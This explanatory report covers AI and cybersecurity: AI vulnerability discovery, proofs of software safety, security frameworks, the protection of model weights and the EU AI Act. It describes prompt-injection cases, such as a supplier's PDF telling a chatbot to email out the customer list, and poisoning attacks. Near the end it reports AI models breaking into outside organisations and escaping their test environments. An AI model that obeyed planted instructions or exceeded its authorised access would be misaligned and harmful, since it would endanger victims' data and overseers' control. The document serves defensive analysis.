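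In October Anthropic opened an opt-in scanning service for open-source projects. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities, accepted six as low-severity vulnerabilities and had yet to assess nine. The 19 rejected reports from Claude may still describe real bugs that no attacker could use, but the maintainers had to spend time on each of them.

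Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organisations in April and added a $35 million fund in August. The Next Web reports that the fund supports patching widely used projects, automating repairs and designing software that rules out whole classes of attack. The $35 million consists of credits for using Claude, which can help maintainers draft patches but do not pay for the time needed to review them.

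Companies that repair their own code have moved much faster. Anthropic's customers used Claude Security to patch more than 2,100 flaws in the tool's first three weeks, and Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser. These organisations have paid staff who can change the code without waiting for anyone else.

### Proving that a program cannot crash

Finding and patching flaws one at a time never shows that none are left. Formal verification aims to show that software always satisfies a stated property, using a mathematical proof that a computer can check.

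Suppose a program reads a list of n entries, numbered from 0 to n − 1. It uses a counter i, which starts at 0 and rises by 1 after each entry, and it reads entry i only if i < n. The counter never falls below 0, and the program checks that it is below n before each read. Every read therefore satisfies

0 ≤ i < n,

so the program can never read past the end of the list, however long the list is. If the programmer had written i ≤ n by mistake, the program would also try to read entry n, which does not exist. The proof would then fail, and the failure would point to the bug. Mistakes of this kind are a common cause of memory errors, which attackers can sometimes use to take control of a program.

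Proofs about real software are far longer. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took about 20 person-years. Language models suit the task of writing these proofs because their mistakes do little harm. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that if a model writes nonsense, the proof checker rejects it and the model has to try again. The checker is small enough for people to examine closely.

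Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote formal proofs for 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years, and it had to repair some libraries before it could prove anything about them.

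The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software. Each has small test programs that pass an input to part of the library. For 239 of these programs, Claude proved that every input smaller than 64 megabytes leads to a normal exit, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, and a fuzzer that tried a million a second for a century would test fewer than 2^52 of them.

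EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the limits of the guarantee. It covers only the parts of each library that the test programs reach, and it assumes a simplified model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor. Most servers and laptops use other kinds of processor and therefore run different compiled code. A proof checker cannot verify that the model matches a real computer, or that the property being proved is the right one.

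A program that never crashes can still do the wrong thing. The patch that produced the wrong colours would satisfy a no-crash property, and so would a login page that accepts any password. Developers would have to state and prove further properties to rule out these faults. Specifying exactly what a login page should do is much harder than specifying that it should not crash.

### Who gains from better tools

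Anthropic argues that defenders will gain in the end, because developers can search their code before releasing it and remove flaws that attackers would otherwise have found. Defenders also have the source code, the tests and permission to make changes. But attackers can use the same or similar models, and Anthropic expects a dangerous period in which people find flaws faster than they repair them.

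An attacker may need only one flaw that the defender has missed. Suppose a company's software contains 100 serious flaws, and the company has a 99 per cent chance of repairing each in time. If these chances are independent, the chance that it repairs all of them is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37,

or little better than one in three. However, a single flaw does not always give an attacker anything valuable. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also needed misplaced credentials and an account with excessive rights, so a company can limit the damage from flaws it has not found.

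Model providers try to give defenders a head start by controlling access to their models. Since October, Anthropic has offered approved security teams three levels of access with progressively fewer safeguards. In its tests of Claude Opus 5.5 on one benchmark, safeguards blocked all 50 tasks under ordinary access. Under the access given to teams approved to carry out authorised attacks, the model completed 34 tasks and none were blocked. This head start may be short. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help.

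The value of the head start depends on how quickly people repair flaws and install the repairs. Anthropic said in May that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to patch. The true average is probably longer, because only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported were patched by then, and the slowest repairs could not yet be included. The systems in DARPA's contest needed 45 minutes to patch a flaw, so most of the delay now seems to come from checking, reviewing and releasing patches rather than writing them.

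Users then have to install the new version. By convention, researchers wait about 45 days after a patch appears before publishing details of the flaw. But patches to open-source programs are public, so an attacker can have a model compare the old and new code to find the flaw, which is the danger LiteLLM warned of.

So far, attackers seem to have used few of the flaws that Anthropic found. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the public CVE catalogue to Anthropic and knew of attacks on only two, or 0.45 per cent. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but it could equally mean that defenders repaired many of the flaws in time, which was the project's purpose. The count also leaves out flaws whose details are still secret.

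The two exploited flaws were an SQL injection in the publishing program Ghost and a weakness in a file server that let attackers forge login sessions. A proof that these programs could not crash would not have prevented either attack.

The gains from using AI to find and repair flaws will probably be uneven. A browser maker with paid engineers and automatic updates can find a flaw, repair it and update most users before an attacker learns of it. A hospital running an old device that depends on a software library maintained by a volunteer may wait months for the same repair, while attackers' tools keep improving.

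## Security frameworks: IBM's blueprint, industry lists, official standards and law

A company that runs a generative AI platform must repair flaws and also decide what the model may read and change, which suppliers to trust and which staff are responsible for each safeguard. Security frameworks are documents that help with these decisions by listing risks, recommending protections or setting requirements.

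Hayagreevan and Khamaru proposed an early security framework for generative AI platforms in a February 2024 paper. They drew on several months of work with IBM's clients in Europe, where they saw business teams hurry to launch AI applications without building in security. They report no tests of their design, so the support for it comes from their consulting experience.

### IBM's six risks and three layers

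The paper divides the work into three layers: the model, the cloud services around it and the governance of the company's AI programme.

At the model layer, it names six serious risks: prompt injection, insecure output handling, training data poisoning, supply chain vulnerabilities, sensitive information disclosure and excessive privileges. Insecure output handling means passing a model's output to a browser or another program without checking it. Hayagreevan and Khamaru think excessive privileges make the other five risks worse, because an attacker who manipulates a model gains whatever access the model has. They advise companies to treat the model as an insider threat, like an employee who might turn against them, and to use other software to control what the model is allowed to do.

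At the cloud layer, the paper mostly applies ordinary security practice in five areas: identity and access, networks, data, applications, and auditing (including logging and monitoring). For example, a company would block all network traffic to the model by default and allow only the networks that need access.

The governance layer covers legal compliance, incident plans, staff training and agreement on which team does what. The company also has to find out where its cloud provider's responsibility ends. The provider usually secures its own servers, but the customer decides which documents a chatbot may search.

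The paper connects these layers with a five-step procedure:

1. List the threats, meaning the ways in which someone could attack the platform.
2. List the risks at each stage, from training data to the model's output.
3. Match each risk to its threats, and each threat to a control, down to the particular setting in the company's cloud service.
4. Group the controls into the five areas and give each one to a team.
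5. Check regularly that the controls work, using software where possible.

Hayagreevan and Khamaru say they have not completed this mapping and offer it as a template. The table shows the completed mapping for the wholesaler's chatbot, which reads company documents and sends emails.

| Risk | Threat to the chatbot | Control | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | A supplier's PDF tells it to email the customer list to a stranger | It can email only the company's own staff | Identity and access |
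| Insecure output handling | An answer contains code that the employee's browser runs | Software removes code and outside images before display | Applications |
| Training data poisoning | Someone adds false answers to the examples used for fine-tuning | A named person approves every new example | Data |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | A tampered gateway library sends API keys to an attacker | The server can contact only approved addresses | Networks |
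| Sensitive information disclosure | A driver asks about pay and receives the salary list | The search covers only documents that the employee may open | Identity and access |
| Excessive privileges | A hijacked chatbot deletes contracts | Its account can read contracts but not change them | Identity and access |

Half of these controls limit access, and they would work however the attack was worded. But a real attack can cross several rows. The Copilot email flaw combined a planted instruction, unchecked output and private data, so a company that gave each row to a different team might have nobody watching the whole attack. The template also has no step for ranking risks by likelihood or cost, so a small firm would have to decide for itself what to do first.

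Some of the paper's warnings later came true. It describes an attacker who uses a model's web-fetching tool to read secrets from the cloud provider's internal address. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also took credentials from this kind of address, though they reached it through a data-processing server instead of a chatbot.

### The proposed injection detector

Hayagreevan and Khamaru also sketch a system for detecting prompt injection. It logs each input and passes it to SecurityBERT, a language model trained on writing about cybersecurity, such as threat reports and the public catalogue of software flaws. It also compares the input with similar examples from a database of known injections. If the system classifies the input as an attack, it can alert staff, open an incident ticket or cut the model's outgoing connections.

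The paper infers from SecurityBERT's training that the model should be good at classifying injections, but gives no detection or false-alarm rate. The inference is doubtful, because a model trained on many attack reports may only recognise security vocabulary, and the Copilot email was worded like ordinary office mail. The database helps only if the new attack resembles an old one.

One suggested improvement is a canary token, a marker that the system adds to the prompt and then checks for in the answer. If the marker is missing, an attacker may have diverted the model from its instructions. This could catch an injection that replaces the whole answer, but it would probably miss one that adds something to an otherwise normal answer, as the Copilot attack did, because the model could still include the marker.

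### Two claims and what happened later

The paper states that "there are no guaranteed protections against prompt injection, at the moment". This is still true. Adaptive attacks got past all 12 defences tested in 2025, and although newer models resist injection much better, they don't offer guaranteed protection.

The paper suggests removing suspicious text from the input, but this would have the same difficulty as the detector with an email like the one sent to Copilot. It also mentions allowing only approved prompts, which would be much safer but would limit chatbot users to choosing from something like a menu.

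The paper's advice on limiting the damage from a successful attack looks better, although one of its examples would not have been enough in the Copilot case. Hayagreevan and Khamaru recommend running a separate model for each tenant (customer organisation). The hostile email and the private files belonged to the same tenant, so this would have protected only other companies. A boundary between outside mail and internal documents would have been more useful, and the paper does recommend trust boundaries between a model, its data and external sources.

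The paper's other claim is that "enterprises must not use open-source models", especially in production. It uses "open-source" to mean models that anyone can download. It argues that nobody can trace a downloaded model's weights to their origin, and that an attacker can upload a doctored copy under a reputable name. Its main example is PoisonGPT, which it lists among "widely seen" malicious models, although PoisonGPT was a research demonstration.

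Later malicious uploads to Hugging Face support the worry about doctored copies, but they are a reason to avoid unknown publishers rather than all downloadable models. A company can also check some publishers' signatures and pin the version it has reviewed. A customer of a hosted model cannot trace its weights either and has to trust the provider.

A complete ban would also have prevented Hugging Face's investigators from using their fallback, GLM-5.2, in July 2026. IBM itself did not follow the rule when it released its Granite code models for anyone to download in May 2024, three months after the paper's date. The paper's injection detector also has an optional component based on Falcon, a family of open-weight models from Abu Dhabi.

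*Securing generative AI platforms and adopting AI for cybersecurity*, a later, undated web version also by Hayagreevan and Khamaru, keeps the six risks but does not repeat the ban. It advises companies to validate where a model came from, which is much more sensible.

### Catalogues of risks and attacks

The best-known list of risks comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit group that publishes free security guidance. OWASP (2026) released the current edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications in August. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the ten categories:

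- prompt injection
- sensitive information disclosure
- excessive agency, meaning that a system can do more than it should
- supply chain risks
- data and model poisoning
- unbounded consumption, such as running up a victim's bill
- misinformation
- hidden context exposure, such as revealing a system prompt
- weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, the lists of numbers that many document searches use
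- improper output handling

All six of IBM's risks have a close counterpart here. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because five of the six share their names and order with entries in OWASP's 2023 list. Hayagreevan and Khamaru say they chose their risks from experience with clients, but they evidently used terms that OWASP had already made popular.

The 2026 edition still ranks prompt injection first. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that relatively few recorded incidents involve it. The ranking may still be right, since companies can miss injections or choose not to report them, but it doesn't measure how often attacks occur.

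Excessive agency is a serious risk for an agent that pays invoices but a minor one for a chatbot that only answers questions about opening hours. OWASP's ranking cannot reflect that difference, so each company has to make its own ranking. In September OWASP (2026) also announced an Agent Control Standard for systems that act through tools.

MITRE ATLAS describes attacks instead of risks. Modelled on MITRE's catalogue of ordinary hacking methods, it groups techniques by the attacker's goal at each stage, such as gaining access or getting data out. It also includes case studies, and MITRE updates it continually. OWASP's list would prompt the wholesaler to ask whether anyone could inject instructions into the chatbot, and ATLAS would help a tester plan the steps of such an attack. ATLAS also gives investigators at different companies shared names for attack methods.

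NIST's 2025 attack taxonomy covers the research in more depth. It defines attacks by the attacker's goal, knowledge and access, and discusses the limits of the known defences, which makes it useful for judging a vendor's claims. For instance, a vendor that reports resistance to "poisoning" should be able to say whether the attacker could change the training data, the weights or both.

### Advice and requirements for organisations

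Google published its Secure AI Framework (SAIF) in 2023 and extended it to agents in 2025. Much of it concerns adding AI to a company's existing security work, such as monitoring and incident response. Google's risk map for the framework separates the duties of model creators from those of model users. For example, the wholesaler cannot remove poisoned examples from a rented model's training data, but it can restrict the tools it connects to that model.

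NIST's Cyber AI Profile, issued as a preliminary draft in December 2025, adapts the institute's general cybersecurity framework to AI. It covers securing AI systems, using AI in defence and resisting attackers who use AI, which makes it the official document closest in scope to IBM's "security of and by" generative AI. It describes outcomes, such as knowing which AI systems the organisation has, and lets each organisation choose how to achieve them.

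ETSI, a European standards body, has gone furthest towards rules that an assessor can check. Its baseline standard, EN 304 223, grew out of a British government code of practice and a 2025 technical specification. It sets out 13 principles covering an AI system's life from design to disposal. Each is divided into provisions, which are either requirements, marked "shall", or recommendations, marked "should". An assessor can ask for evidence that the wholesaler meets a requirement, which is difficult to do with an entry on a list of risks.

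A company can satisfy such a requirement and still be vulnerable. For example, an assessor may confirm that someone has tested a chatbot against prompt injection, but the test may have used only old attacks.

### Protecting the weights from theft

OWASP's 2023 list included model theft, but the 2026 list has no separate category for it. Most companies in the list's audience rent their models and have no valuable weights to steal. For a developer of leading models, theft of the weights file could be the most serious breach. The thief would have the whole model and could use it outside the developer's control. The developer could not recall the file, whereas it can interrupt distillation by closing accounts.

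*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, identifies 38 ways to attack a developer, including bribing staff, breaking into the building and exploiting unknown software flaws. It also defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Approximate budget for the attack |
|---|---|---|
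| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | $1 billion |

Their recommendations include keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, giving fewer people access, and preparing for disloyal staff. They thought companies could not reach level 5 at the time and would need help from national security agencies to do so.

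A developer can also take advantage of the file's size. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. If the servers that hold it can send out no more than 100 kilobytes a second, copying the file would take

2,000,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 20,000,000 seconds,

or about 231 days. This gives the security team a long time to notice. A thief who first rounded the weights to four bits each would need only about 58 days, so the limit has to work alongside monitoring. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced preliminary limits of this kind.

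The budgets in the table may already be too high, because AI agents can do some of the work. Discussing the 2025 spying campaign, Anthropic's investigator suggested that a smaller group can now attempt what once took about ten professionals. If so, a developer that prepared for level 2 attackers may face methods that RAND expected only at level 3.

| Framework | Version | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
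| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | August 2026 | Catalogue of risks, with mitigations |
| MITRE ATLAS | Updated continually | Catalogue of attack methods |
| NIST attack taxonomy | March 2025 | Catalogue and definitions |
| Google's SAIF | 2023, extended in 2025 | Advice on organising security |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft, December 2025 | Outcomes to aim for |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | European standard, following a 2025 specification | Requirements that an assessor can check |
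| RAND security levels | May 2024 | Benchmarks for protecting weights |

None of these binds a company by itself, but a customer can write one into a contract, and a regulator can use one to judge whether a company took reasonable care.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act does bind companies, and two of its articles deal directly with cybersecurity.

Article 15 covers high-risk AI systems, which include safety components of some regulated products and systems for certain sensitive uses, such as choosing job applicants. A program that scores CVs would probably count, but the wholesaler's contract chatbot probably would not. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 15* requires such systems to have an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity and to resist outsiders' attempts to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, their protections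 must address poisoned data, poisoned models, inputs designed to cause mistakes and attacks on confidentiality.

Article 15 does not name prompt injection, but a CV that contains hidden instructions to approve the candidate is an obvious attempt to change an output. Perhaps no system built on a language model could comply if the article required complete resistance, but the duty applies to the whole system, so safeguards outside the model should count. For example, a recruiter could remove hidden text from CVs and have a person review the scores.

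The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, citing delays in technical standards and in the national bodies that will assess compliance. A system already on the market by the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. A private employer could therefore keep using a CV scorer launched in November 2027 without the duties applying, unless it was significantly redesigned. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

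*Article 55* covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. It requires their providers to test the models against attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and maintain "adequate" cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The accompanying explanation, *Recital 115*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, extends the protection throughout the model's life where appropriate. It lists model theft among the dangers to consider, so protecting model weights is partly a legal duty for these providers.

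An engineer cannot tell from the words "appropriate" and "adequate" what to build. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal problems and shortcomings in both articles. Until an official European standard exists, providers of the most capable models can rely on an approved code of practice to show that they comply with Article 55. Providers that do not follow the code must show another adequate way of complying.

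Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. The Commission can fine a provider only for breaking the rules intentionally or negligently, or for failing to comply with certain requests from the Commission.

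Article 93 of the Act allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a provider that refuses risks a fine. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that fines are the most the Commission's AI Office can impose and that it cannot restrict models from the European market, which seems too strong given Article 93. His doubt that a restriction would matter if people could still reach the model online is more convincing, especially for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

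The 2026 regulation gives the AI Office further powers over the AI systems it supervises directly, such as a chatbot that a company builds on its own model. The Office can inspect premises, demand access to a system and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily income or turnover.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission soon faced a difficult case in using its enforcement powers. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July 2026, and Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. MLex reported that by early September the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies worldwide, and that another incident had come to light in which OpenAI's models targeted a German website.

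*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that they had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient. Its requests cover security, outside evaluation and monitoring how people use models. One question is whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The European Commission also convened its panel of independent experts on 9 October to discuss models escaping control.

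On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations. Unnamed people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that proceedings could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

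The companies' best defence may be that the Act does not apply to "research, testing and development" on models before they reach the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. If these provisions cover the incidents, the duties in Article 55 may not have applied to the tests.

The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent inside Hugging Face's servers was certainly affecting the real world. However, the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial outside a laboratory to gather reliable data, which describes a planned trial better than an accidental escape. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, told MLex that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent gets out. That is a strong argument about what the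 law should achieve, but a court would still need to find support for it in the Act's wording.

The Commission told MLex that a company's internal use of a model, including this kind of testing, might count as placing it on the market. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, reads the exemption as covering the period before any deployment, internal or external. On that reading, a developer that already uses a model for its own work could not rely on the exemption just because the public has no access. Apollo acknowledges some uncertainty, because the Act's wording on internal use refers clearly to AI *systems* but less clearly to general-purpose *models*.

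Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could instead count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. This fits the purpose of the rules fairly well, because the European Commission lists cyberattacks and loss of human control among the dangers that providers of the most capable models must address, possibly before release. It would still be unclear whether the exemption applies.

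The July intrusion happened after the duties began to apply but before the Commission could impose fines, so OpenAI could argue that a later fine would be retroactive. The Commission could still ask how OpenAI contains its models now.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to explain its reading of the exemption soon. He thinks legislators need to update the law if the exemption covers models that escape during tests. The Commission plans to decide each incident separately, which gives companies little guidance on how securely they must run tests.

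### Whether frameworks reduce incidents

No published study appears to show that companies have fewer generative AI incidents after adopting one of these frameworks. Researchers have measured the effects of individual controls, such as separating planning from reading untrusted text, but a framework combines many controls and leaves much of the implementation to each company.

It would be difficult to study whether a framework reduces incidents, because recorded incidents are rare. Suppose that 1 per cent of companies have a recorded incident each year and that a framework halves this rate. Researchers would need about 4,700 companies with the framework and 4,700 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference within a year. They would also need reliable reporting. A framework that improved monitoring might lead companies to discover more incidents, so a successful one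 could look harmful at first.

The nearest evidence comes from ordinary cybersecurity. Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme, certifies that organisations have basic protections such as prompt software updates. The government says organisations with these controls make 92 per cent fewer insurance claims. Some of that difference may be because careful organisations are more likely to seek certification. The scheme also requires a short list of specific measures, whereas a company can say it follows OWASP's list or SAIF without changing its systems.
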